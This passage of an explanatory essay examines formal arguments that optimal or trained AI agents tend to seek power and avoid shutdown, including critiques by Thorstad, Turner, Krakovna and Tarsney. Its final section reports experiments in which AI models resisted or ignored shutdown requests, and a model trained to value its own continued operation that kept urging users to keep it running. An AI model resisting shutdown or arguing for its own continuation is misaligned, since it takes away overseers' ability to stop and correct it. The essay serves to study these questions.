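The new members appear because a permutation can swap the reward at a single dial position with the reward in y. This turns a goal that ignores the dial into one that depends on it.

The conclusion also depends on the robot controlling the dial. Suppose the ten terminal states have the rewards 1 to 10. There are 45 ways to choose which two of these go to y and z, and left is best in 36 of them if the robot can set the dial. If the dial spins at random, going left is worth the average of the other eight rewards, and left is best in 10 of the 45.

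### Who decides what counts as a state?

The critic who raised the one-way street also argued that POWER depends on arbitrary choices about what to include in a state. Suppose a student is choosing between college and a gap year, and describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If we include the blog's text in the state, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, so the possible futures form a tree that branches equally at every point. With independent random rewards, all the states the student can reach at a given step have the same POWER, whereas if we leave the text out, the gap year might lead to more POWER than college.

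Turner (2021) once shared this objection but answers it in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. In the post's Pac-Man example, one could object that the game-over state after the red ghost catches Pac-Man is really 5 googolplex different states that look alike (a googolplex is $10^{10^{100}}$). Optimal policies would then tend to make Pac-Man die immediately, because dying would offer more outcomes than surviving.

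Turner replies that this is a factual claim about the agent and that it is false. Designers decide what information an agent receives, such as camera images or game screens, and which outputs count as its actions. These encodings, together with how the environment works, determine the MDP. If the agent always receives the same screen, the MDP has only one state.

Adam Shimi agreed with the conclusion but not with this argument. He argued that even if the encodings fix the MDP, someone has to choose them, and that choice is also a modelling decision. For example, a designer could give Pac-Man three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and survival. Surviving and dying would then offer one outcome each, so neither would have an advantage. Shimi expected designers to balance simplicity against performance, and thought most reasonable encodings would lead to similar conclusions about power-seeking.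 Turner found that plausible but didn't claim it, and proposed making a separate prediction for each encoding an agent might have.

By the homomorphism test, Shimi's three states are enough for a goal that treats every outcome of surviving alike, because merging those outcomes doesn't change the optimal behaviour. They are too few for any other goal. Turner's reply excludes distinctions that the agent's inputs don't contain, but those inputs usually contain many distinctions that the agent's goal ignores. For example, a robot with a camera can see the dial's position even if its reward doesn't depend on the dial. Fixing the inputs therefore doesn't determine which reward functions to count.

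Small design choices can also change the prediction. In Turner's version of Pac-Man, the game-over screen shows the final position, so different deaths are different outcomes. If the screen were blank, every death would lead to the same state. A player who survives now could still reach that state later, as long as a ghost could still catch the player. For an agent that maximises average reward, surviving for now would then be optimal under every reward function instead of most.

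### States, observations and actions

The blog matters because it lets a goal depend on the agent's past actions. Turner later examined this with an agent that sees a screen of four pixels for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies" and its later actions don't affect what it sees. The table compares dying with flipping the second pixel, for goals that depend on different things.

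| What the goal depends on | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after flipping the second pixel | Tendency to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 8 | Moderate |
| The whole sequence of observations | 1 | $4^{49}$, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$ | Strong |
| The whole sequence of actions and observations | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | None |

Turner counts 16 final screens for a surviving agent because four pixels have 16 combinations. Only eight are reachable, since each step flips exactly one pixel and 50 flips can't change whether the number of lit pixels is odd or even. Surviving is therefore optimal for at least 8/9 of the permuted versions of every goal that depends only on the final state. If the goal depends on the whole sequence of observations, dying is strictly better for at most about one version in $3 \times 10^{29}$.

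If the goal can also depend on actions, the tendency disappears. A dead agent can still choose actions, and although these don't change the screen, the goal may assign some sequences of them a higher value than others. Dying and flipping the second pixel are then followed by equally many possible histories. Swapping the values of these two sets of histories turns every goal that favours dying into one that favours surviving, and vice versa, so the two kinds of goal are equally common. Any behaviour is optimal for some goal of this kind. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the original power-seeking paper, gives the example of a robot that twitches constantly, which is optimal if the goal assigns 1 to that sequence of twitches and 0 to every other sequence. Turner expects optimal behaviour for a randomly chosen goal over actions and observations to look like random twitching.

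The same reasoning applies to the blog. If the reward doesn't depend on the blog, removing its text from the state description is a homomorphism, because the blog doesn't affect anything else. Every goal from the original environment therefore has the same optimal actions with or without the blog. The differences in POWER disappear only when we also count goals that depend on the blog's text. Turner made a similar point in reply to the critic, that reward functions carried over from the original environment are unusual in not depending on the record of actions, so they can still favour avoiding shutdown even if most reward functions in the enlarged environment don't.

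The critic responded that such records need not be artificial. If the state gives the position of every atom, different actions may always leave different traces. Turner pointed out that an ordinary trace, such as a security camera's recording, stops reflecting the agent's choices once the agent is dead. The record removes the tendency to survive only if it keeps reflecting those choices after death. The critic accepted that where an agent can lose its influence over the environment, we can generally expect it to have higher POWER if it keeps that influence.

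A chatbot that acts as a salesperson is a more natural case. Suppose its state is the text of the conversation, including anything it writes after the customer has closed the window. The customer's departure then doesn't reduce the chatbot's options, and no message has an advantage when all goals about the text are counted. If the state also describes the physical world, where someone could switch the chatbot off, some messages may keep more options open than others. The critic argued that a chatbot rewarded for the money customers pay might do best by taking over their computers. Turner didn't deny that a particular reward could have this effect, but asked why most rewards would.

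The critic also suggested giving simple goals more weight than complicated ones. Turner doubted that this would settle the matter, because a goal that rewards an agent for starting with a particular sequence of actions is also simple. Weighting goals by simplicity also makes counting them harder, since describing a permuted goal may require describing the permutation too. Shah argued that this adds only a small constant to the length of the description, but withdrew the argument after the critic objected that the addition may have to include a model of the whole environment.

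Chess programs can favour moves that keep more options open even without a sensible goal. Don Beal and Martin Smith tested programs that gave positions random values, and found that those that searched further ahead consistently beat those that searched less far. A move that allows many continuations has more chances of leading to a high value, so a deeper search tends to keep the pieces mobile, which is useful in chess. A program that looks only at the position immediately after each move compares one random value per move, so it doesn't favour mobility.

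### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the dependence on states to pose a dilemma for the power-seeking theorems. He replaces the shutdown state in the eight-state environment with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave. Inside Dreamland, the agent can go from any state to any other in one step. These states could be harmless internal processes such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of the options on the left and right. Three states suffice if the agent can also stay in each of them, because one state can match R0 and the other two can match R1 and R2. By Proposition 6.9, entering Dreamland is then at least as likely to be optimal as going left, and at least as likely as going right, for most reward distributions and at every discount rate.

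Defenders of the theorems could accept this result, but Thorstad argues that the threat would then be easy to remove, because developers could teach their agents about Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but points out that it abandons the style of argument used to predict shutdown avoidance. If replacing one shutdown state with a large network hardly changes behaviour, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

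Someone can accept the result and still deny that Dreamland would work as a safety measure, because an agent that wants to build factories gains nothing from a thousand ways of counting sheep. But this argument requires knowing something about the agent's goals, so it no longer relies on the count alone.

The other reply amounts to the homomorphism test. If the reward is the same throughout Dreamland, we can merge its states into one terminal state and recover the original environment. A defender could therefore count only goals that treat Dreamland as a single outcome. But they would need a reason to merge the dreams while still counting the outcomes of staying active separately. If the agent also valued all of those outcomes alike, there would be two outcomes, and neither would have an advantage. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) similarly concludes that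 we can't always rank options by power without substantive information about an agent's final goals.

### Rewards built from features

People who design rewards usually base them on observable features, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man or touchdowns scored in football. Few would think to specify a reward that assigns an unrelated number to every possible game screen. Turner therefore extended the theorems to rewards of the form

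$$R(s) = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{feat}(s),$$

where $\mathrm{feat}(s)$ is a list of numbers that describes the state and $\alpha$ gives the weight of each feature. We then count permutations of the weights instead of permutations of the rewards of individual states.

In one of Turner's examples, an agent starts in the middle of a small grid and maximises its average reward. It can go left and settle on a blank square or a triangle, or go right and settle on another blank square, a circle or a star. The highest reward is on the right in 3/5 of the ways to assign five different rewards to these squares.

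Suppose the reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on. The triangle, circle and star have the feature vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while both blank squares have (0, 0, 0). The weights 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the shapes in six ways. Left is best in the two that give the triangle the 3, and right is best in the other four. Right's share rises to 2/3 because the blank squares always have the same reward and so give neither side an advantage. If all the weights are negative, the agent does best on a blank square, and left and right tie. Right is therefore optimal for at least 2/3 of the permutations of every weight vector.

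Using features can also weaken a tendency. If the only features are being alive and being dead, each has the larger weight in half of the arrangements, so there is no tendency to survive, even if giving every state its own reward would favour survival by a thousand to one.

A tendency found by permuting states carries over to features if the two descriptions fit together. Let $\phi$ be the permutation of states that places a copy of the left-hand options on the right. We need a permutation $\sigma$ of the features such that

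$$\mathrm{feat}(\phi(s)) = \sigma(\mathrm{feat}(s)) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Applying $\phi$ to a state and then reading its features must give the same result as reading the original state's features and then permuting them with $\sigma$ (the two operations must commute). In the shape example, $\phi$ swaps the triangle with the circle and one blank square with the other, and $\sigma$ swaps the triangle feature with the circle feature. Every feature vector available on the left then has a permuted counterpart on the right, so we can pair each weight vector that favours left with a different one that favours right, as in the original proof.

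The condition can fail even in a symmetric environment. Suppose the features are the agent's two coordinates. From the start at (0, 0), going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). A half-turn about the start exchanges the two sides and preserves the transitions. But the only permutations of the features are the identity and the swap, and neither maps (−1, 0) to a square on the right. If both weights are −1, the agent can get 2 per step on the left and at most −1 on the right. This weight vector is the only one in its orbit, so there is no tendency to go right.

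The half-turn reverses the sign of both feature coordinates. If we count sign reversals as well as swaps, the weights (−1, −1) are in the same orbit as (1, 1), which favours right, and the two directions tie in every orbit. Including sign reversals is justified if someone who might have specified one goal might equally have specified its opposite.

The signs of reward weights often matter in practice. Turner considers an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II whose reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. The agent should gather any resource with a positive weight, but if all the weights are negative, it should throw its resources away. Permuting the weights never turns one case into the other. One commenter added that an agent with a large stock to dispose of might still have to build infrastructure first, or attack an opponent who could interfere, so negative weights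 might not rule out power-seeking in some versions of the game.

### When merging leaves the count unchanged

Turner and Tadepalli allow for restrictions on goals more generally. They start with a set of plausible parameter settings and count only the members of each orbit that belong to that set. Proving a tendency then requires permutations that turn the plausible settings favouring one outcome into other plausible settings.

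Suppose that, at the fork with the dial, only goals that ignore the dial are plausible. Swapping the reward at one dial position with the reward in y produces an implausible goal, so this swap can't support a tendency. Of the 90 members of each orbit, only two are plausible, and both favour the same direction. Permuting the weights of three features, "in x", "in y" and "in z", recovers the original count over six arrangements.

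The commuting condition resembles the definition of a homomorphism, but it requires that permuted goals still depend only on the features, not that states with the same features have matching transitions. In the shape example, the two blank squares have the same features but lead to different shapes, so a homomorphism that keeps the shapes apart can't merge them.

An orbit count stays the same after merging if both kinds of requirement hold. Let $f$ be a homomorphism between rewardless MDPs, and let $\bar R$ be a reward function for the smaller one. Suppose that every permutation $\phi$ in the group we are counting over keeps merged states together. It then permutes whole blocks, by a permutation $\bar\phi$ that satisfies $f(\phi(s)) = \bar\phi(f(s))$. This is the commuting condition with $f$ in place of the features. It implies that

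$$\bar R\big(f(\phi^{-1}(s))\big) = \bar R\big(\bar\phi^{-1}(f(s))\big),$$

so permuting the rewards before merging gives the same result as permuting them afterwards. The members of the two orbits therefore match one-to-one, and optimal value equivalence ensures that matching members favour the same actions.

Dynamics-preserving permutations meet this condition at the fork with the hall. They can rearrange the dial positions and swap y with z, but they can't exchange a dial position with y, because y lies beyond the hall and the dial positions don't. A goal that ignores the dial therefore has the same orbit as without the dial. If we remove the hall, all ten terminal states are one step from the fork, and every permutation of them preserves the transitions. Some of these permutations separate the dial positions, so the condition fails. If the ten states all have different rewards, left is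 best in 80% of the arrangements, compared with a third without the dial, even though every permutation counted is a true symmetry of the environment.

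## Do the counting results reach trained agents?

The theorems about optimal policies count reward functions, but a trained agent may not be optimal for any of them. Turner and Tadepalli therefore replace optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if permuting its settings redirects it from one set of outcomes to another. The procedure can be a whole training run, with the reward function as its setting and the trained agent's behaviour as its outcome.

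### One permutation or several

Let $p(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that a procedure with setting $\theta$ leads to an outcome in the set $A$. The procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is one permutation $\phi$ such that, for every $\theta$,

$$p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta) \quad \text{implies} \quad p(A \mid \phi\theta) < p(B \mid \phi\theta).$$

Since $\phi$ maps different settings to different settings, at least as many settings in each orbit favour $B$ as favour $A$. This is the pairing argument from the example of the cupboard and the study, but without the assumption that the agent is optimal.

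The $n$-fold version uses $n$ permutations, which must meet three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$.
2. The permuted settings all belong to the set of plausible settings.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

If $m$ plausible settings in an orbit favour $A$, each of the $n$ permutations turns them into $m$ plausible settings that favour $B$. These $n$ sets don't overlap, so at least $nm$ plausible settings favour $B$. That is at least $n/(n+1)$ of the plausible settings in the orbit that favour either $A$ or $B$.

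In the simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes (dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple), we can swap the ghost's utility with the cherry's or with the apple's, so $n = 2$. The third condition prevents double counting. Suppose we replaced the second swap with a rotation that moves the ghost's utility to the cherry, the cherry's to the apple and the apple's to the ghost. When dying has the highest utility, both permutations would then move that utility to the cherry, and the two settings that favour dying would produce only two new settings instead of four.

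The second condition can also reduce $n$. If designers would always give the apple the lowest utility, only the swap with the cherry produces a plausible setting, and the guaranteed share falls from two-thirds to half. If they would always give the ghost the highest utility, neither swap produces a plausible setting, and a utility maximiser dies under every plausible setting.

The table shows the probability of dying under four ways of choosing. The noisy chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to $e$ raised to its utility. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

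| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Noisy chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 0 | 1 | under 0.001 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0 | 1 | under 0.001 | 0 |

The first three procedures each favour dying in two cases and surviving in four. The satisficer favours surviving in two cases and favours neither outcome in the rest. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same holds for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, if $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$.

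We can infer little about what an agent wants from a result this general. The definition of retargetable excludes a procedure that always dies, but it includes one that ignores its settings and picks one of the three outcomes at random, because that procedure survives two-thirds of the time.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to the video game Montezuma's Revenge, asking whether an agent will leave the first room. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys and other items. Learning agents long struggled with the game because rewards are so rare.

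The answer depends on what we permute. The player has five possible first moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. A procedure that picks the move with the highest immediate reward will choose a fatal move in at least four-fifths of the decided settings. A procedure that picks the final screen with the highest reward will usually climb down, because a living player can reach far more screens. Both procedures are retargetable, but they lead to opposite predictions.

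The paper first considers the final screen, which is what the player sees after 1,000 steps. If $n$ times as many possible final screens are outside the first room as inside it, at least $n$ times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying. For learning agents, the paper instead uses a reward that adds up a fixed amount for each item the player holds at the end, and it permutes those amounts. The table separates the cases by how much the argument assumes.

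| Procedure | Does it tend to leave? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the final screen with the highest reward | Yes | Proof, given that most screens lie outside the room |
| DQN, an older learning algorithm | No | It never gets out, whatever the reward |
| A learner that can explore three more rooms | Yes | Argument from assumptions about what it learns |
| Go-Explore, an algorithm built for exploration | Probably | Judgement about how well it explores |

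In the third case, the first room contains a key and the other rooms contain a sword. The argument is that if the learner stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it leave. But a player who explores can finish with both items, so leaving is best whenever both values are positive, and swapping them doesn't change that. The swap therefore matters only for a learner that behaves suboptimally, and the argument doesn't establish how such a learner would respond.

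The paper then speculates that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. Almost any algorithm will learn to stay at the start if we reward the agent only for that, but only a very capable one will learn to reach the end of the game if we move the reward there. On this view, today's agents are safe partly because they can't yet learn the long action sequences needed to resist their designers, and more capable agents would tend to seek power. The paper labels the step from rewards to internal goals as speculation.

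### When does permuting the reward redirect training?

Unlike an optimal policy, a learner may not adjust to every change in the reward. In the earlier fork example, room x is one step to the left and rooms y and z lie beyond a hall on the right. A robot tries the nearest room first and keeps returning to the first room that gives it a positive reward. With rewards of 3, 1 and 0, it ends up going left in four of the six arrangements, although going right is optimal in four of them. No permutation of the rewards can turn all four left-hand cases into right-hand ones, because the robot goes right in only two arrangements. Permuting the rewards also changes how hard each one is to find.

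Dynamics-preserving permutations avoid this problem. Suppose all three rooms open directly off the fork, and the learner respects every permutation of them in the sense used for ordinary trained policies. The induction used there also works when the reward moves with the rooms, so training on the permuted reward produces the permuted policies with the same probabilities. If training on $R$ usually leads to x, then training after swapping the rewards of x and y usually leads to y. The same argument applies to swapping x with the third room, so at least two-thirds of the decided cases favour avoiding x, however badly the agent learns.

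We can derive retargetability from properties of the learner when the permutation is a true symmetry of the environment. The permutations behind the shutdown results are not true symmetries, because a lone terminal state has no counterpart elsewhere in the environment, so we have to establish retargetability for them by other means.

### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar try to account for what training rules out in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the trained agent's actions were optimal in the states it visited during training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end are both compatible with training. When researchers moved the coin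 after training, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The trained agent then faces a new state where it can shut down or do something else. Shutdown leads to a terminal state the agent hasn't visited. Some of the other reachable states are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. Only rewards in unvisited states may be permuted, since changing the others could contradict the training data.

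Let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the reward for shutdown, $r$ the reward in a recurrent state, and $v$ the expected discounted number of visits the agent can make to that state. Shutdown pays its reward only once. If shutdown is strictly best, then $r_{\text{off}} > v r$. Swapping the two rewards makes the recurrent state worth $v r_{\text{off}}$ and shutdown worth only $r$. If $v > 1$ and no reward is negative,

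$$v\, r_{\text{off}} > r_{\text{off}} > v r \ge r,$$

so avoiding shutdown becomes better. With $n$ such recurrent states there are $n$ suitable swaps, and at least $n/(n+1)$ of the decided goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown. At a discount rate of 0.9, a room where the agent can stay qualifies if it is up to 22 steps away. Four such rooms guarantee a share of four-fifths.

These permutations are restricted by the training data but don't have to preserve the transitions. If they did, the only terminal state would have to stay in place, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

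Much of the result comes from how the model treats shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' theorems, an agent that shuts down collects the terminal state's reward for ever, but in this model it collects that reward only once. At a discount rate of 0.99, the shutdown reward has to be 100 times a neighbouring room's per-step reward to match staying in that room. A very patient agent therefore avoids shutdown under almost any goal that gives some reward to a state it can stay in, even before we permute anything.

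The ban on negative rewards is just as important. Suppose the agent can shut down or stay in one of two rooms, and the three outcomes have rewards −1, −2 and −3 in some order. At a discount rate of 0.9, shutting down gives a return of at least −3, while staying in a room gives at most −10, so shutdown is best for every member of the orbit.

The claim that permuting unvisited rewards always preserves compatibility also has a gap. Suppose a robot stayed at a charger worth 1 per step during training and never entered the cellar next door. A goal that rewards shutdown with 5 and the cellar with 0 is compatible with this behaviour. If we swap those rewards, the robot should have gone to the cellar, so the new goal is incompatible. The proof therefore needs a further assumption, for example that the agent couldn't have reached any of the swapped states during training.

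Krakovna and Kramar list several other assumptions for future work to examine. They assume that the agent learns a goal and that training selects this goal at random from the compatible set. They also assume that the environment is finite, the discount rate is high, and the new situation is so different that the agent can't return to any state it knows from training.

### Rewards and goals

Turner has since criticised the assumption that training gives an agent a reward function as its goal. In 2022, he argued that reward is mainly a signal that changes the network's weights. It reinforces some behaviour during training, but this doesn't ensure that the agent will pursue reward in new situations. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge the point in a footnote, where they describe their use of "reward function" as somewhat loose.

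In an online discussion of the shutdown result, Turner argued that its assumptions are known to be poor approximations. His example was a simulated mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse tended to go to the top right and sometimes went for the cheese. A goal picked at random from the goals compatible with its training could reward any square in the new mazes, so it would almost never produce this behaviour. Turner added that he regretted the time he had spent on the power-seeking work.

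Krakovna replied that the result is meant to predict only whether the agent will avoid shutdown, and that staying active would help with most goals the mouse might have learned. Another participant pointed out that a policy can be optimal for some reward function even if nothing in the network represents one. Turner answered that we can fit a reward function to almost any behaviour afterwards, which doesn't help us predict it.

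This criticism is a bigger problem for the training-compatible goal set than for the retargetability theorem, in which the reward is an input to training, not a description of what the network represents. Applying the theorem still requires evidence that permuting the reward redirects the result of training.

### Could training easily have produced the permuted values?

Thorstad makes a related objection about values. A count over permuted goals might matter if an agent that accepts shutdown could easily have ended up with one of those goals. But suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values makes robbery the better option, yet it doesn't follow that a slightly different upbringing would have produced a robber. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, the share of permutations in which a crime is the best option rises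 from one in two to 18 in 24, but the person is no more likely to become a criminal.

A defender can reply that this example assumes training an AI works about as well as raising a child. The CoinRun agent, for instance, learned the wrong goal despite correct rewards. Thorstad answers that such failures come from simple systems, and that broader training makes them less likely. Counting permutations can't settle this disagreement because it is about learning.

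Restricting the permutations to unvisited states only partly answers the objection, because trained networks usually extend what they have learned to new states. Suppose an agent's goal gives weight to just two features, holding the coin and being at the end of the level. Shutdown has neither feature, so its reward is always zero. Swapping that reward with the reward for holding the coin gives a goal that no choice of weights can express, so the second condition for retargetability fails. The agent may still avoid shutdown, because it can't collect a coin while it is off. But that argument depends on what the goal is. If training had also rewarded stopping on request, the agent might prefer to stop.

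### How much can power predict?

In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher Dmitri Gallow studies agents with randomly selected desires and finds only modest biases in what they choose. He concludes that we shouldn't give "better than even odds" to such an agent promoting its own survival (quoted in Clark 2026, *The Veto Variable*). Gallow finds a bias towards keeping options open, but Thorstad reports that he also argues that disempowering people might close options off, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

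Clark replies that an agent must keep operating for a time to achieve some goals, so an early shutdown makes those goals harder to achieve, whatever the distribution of goals. The reply covers only agents that treat their goal as settled and see no value in being corrected. Clark also concedes that we can't predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

Tarsney takes a more favourable view of power in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. In the paper's model, an agent chooses between branches of a decision tree, and each branch gives it access to certain lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). Its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that stays the same when the outcomes are permuted. The paper also assumes that no utility function is ruled out in advance and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

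Under these assumptions, an agent is more likely than not to choose a branch that offers every lottery available on the other branch and at least one more. This result needs no permutation, because the larger set of lotteries contains the smaller set itself, not just a permuted copy. It also supports a bias towards survival, if an agent that survives can get the same lottery by doing nothing as it would by dying. This condition is an idealisation, since people may react to an agent that is inactive but still running.

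If the larger set contains only a permuted copy of the smaller one, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not always more likely. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up leads to a lottery that gives three outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones, so going down offers more power. But the agent is equally likely to go up or down, because it goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the reverse, and the two preferences are equally likely.

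Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can predict, for every pair of options, which one such an agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate any one outcome, leaving equal chances of the other nine. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest.

| Agent's values | Expected utility of eliminating one outcome | Expected utility of boosting one outcome |
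|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An observer who treats all ten outcomes alike could still think the agent is far more likely to be easy to please than hard to please, or the reverse. Permutation symmetry therefore can't determine which option is more attractive, because that depends on which kind of agent it is.

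An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position is better for it, whatever its utility function. By continuity, near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that power is a better predictor for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless the attempt would require great sacrifices or their prospects are already good without it. Power may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest can't hope to come close to absolute power. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems resemble random ones.

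### Measured shutdown avoidance

Experiments since 2025 have tested whether AI agents accept being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which 13 models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated resistance in the three models they tested.

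*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) later tested seven newer models by inserting requests to stop into recordings of agents working on programming and other computer tasks. The models could check whether a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases in the three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on one set.

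In a version without the check, Fable 5's rate on that set rose from 0% to 23%. Its training had not changed, so the rate depends heavily on the situation. The agents that kept working often gave no reason, but some doubted that the request was genuine or wanted to finish the task. Some of that caution is useful. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in the data that agents read, Fable 5 stopped for one of 32, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26.

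These figures count against the idea that current agents generally resist a clear, verified request to stop. They neither confirm nor refute a claim about most permuted rewards, because developers chose what to train these models for and the seven commercial products aren't a sample from an orbit of reward functions. Resistance would also be weak evidence of an instrumental motive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment on 16 models in which a harmful act was the only way for the model to preserve its goal. The models sometimes justified their actions by citing the organisation's interests instead of their own survival, and the review couldn't distinguish self-preservation from simpler responses to the scenario.

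*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a study that does vary the training, describes training a model on responses that treat its continued operation as worth preserving, then testing it in 36 new scenarios. In one, the model worked at a university help desk during an account migration and kept recommending that the university leave it running, although the user had asked only for a short incident note. This shows that training can instil self-preservation that carries over to new situations. But the researchers trained for self-preservation, so the experiment can't show whether it arises as a means to other goals.

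A direct test would keep the environment and learning algorithm fixed, train many agents on permuted versions of the same reward, and offer each agent a shutdown option. If there are four suitable rooms to stay in, the theory predicts that at least four-fifths of the agents with a clear preference will avoid shutdown. Comparing permutations that preserve the transitions with ones that don't would also show how far retargetability extends beyond the cases where symmetry guarantees it.
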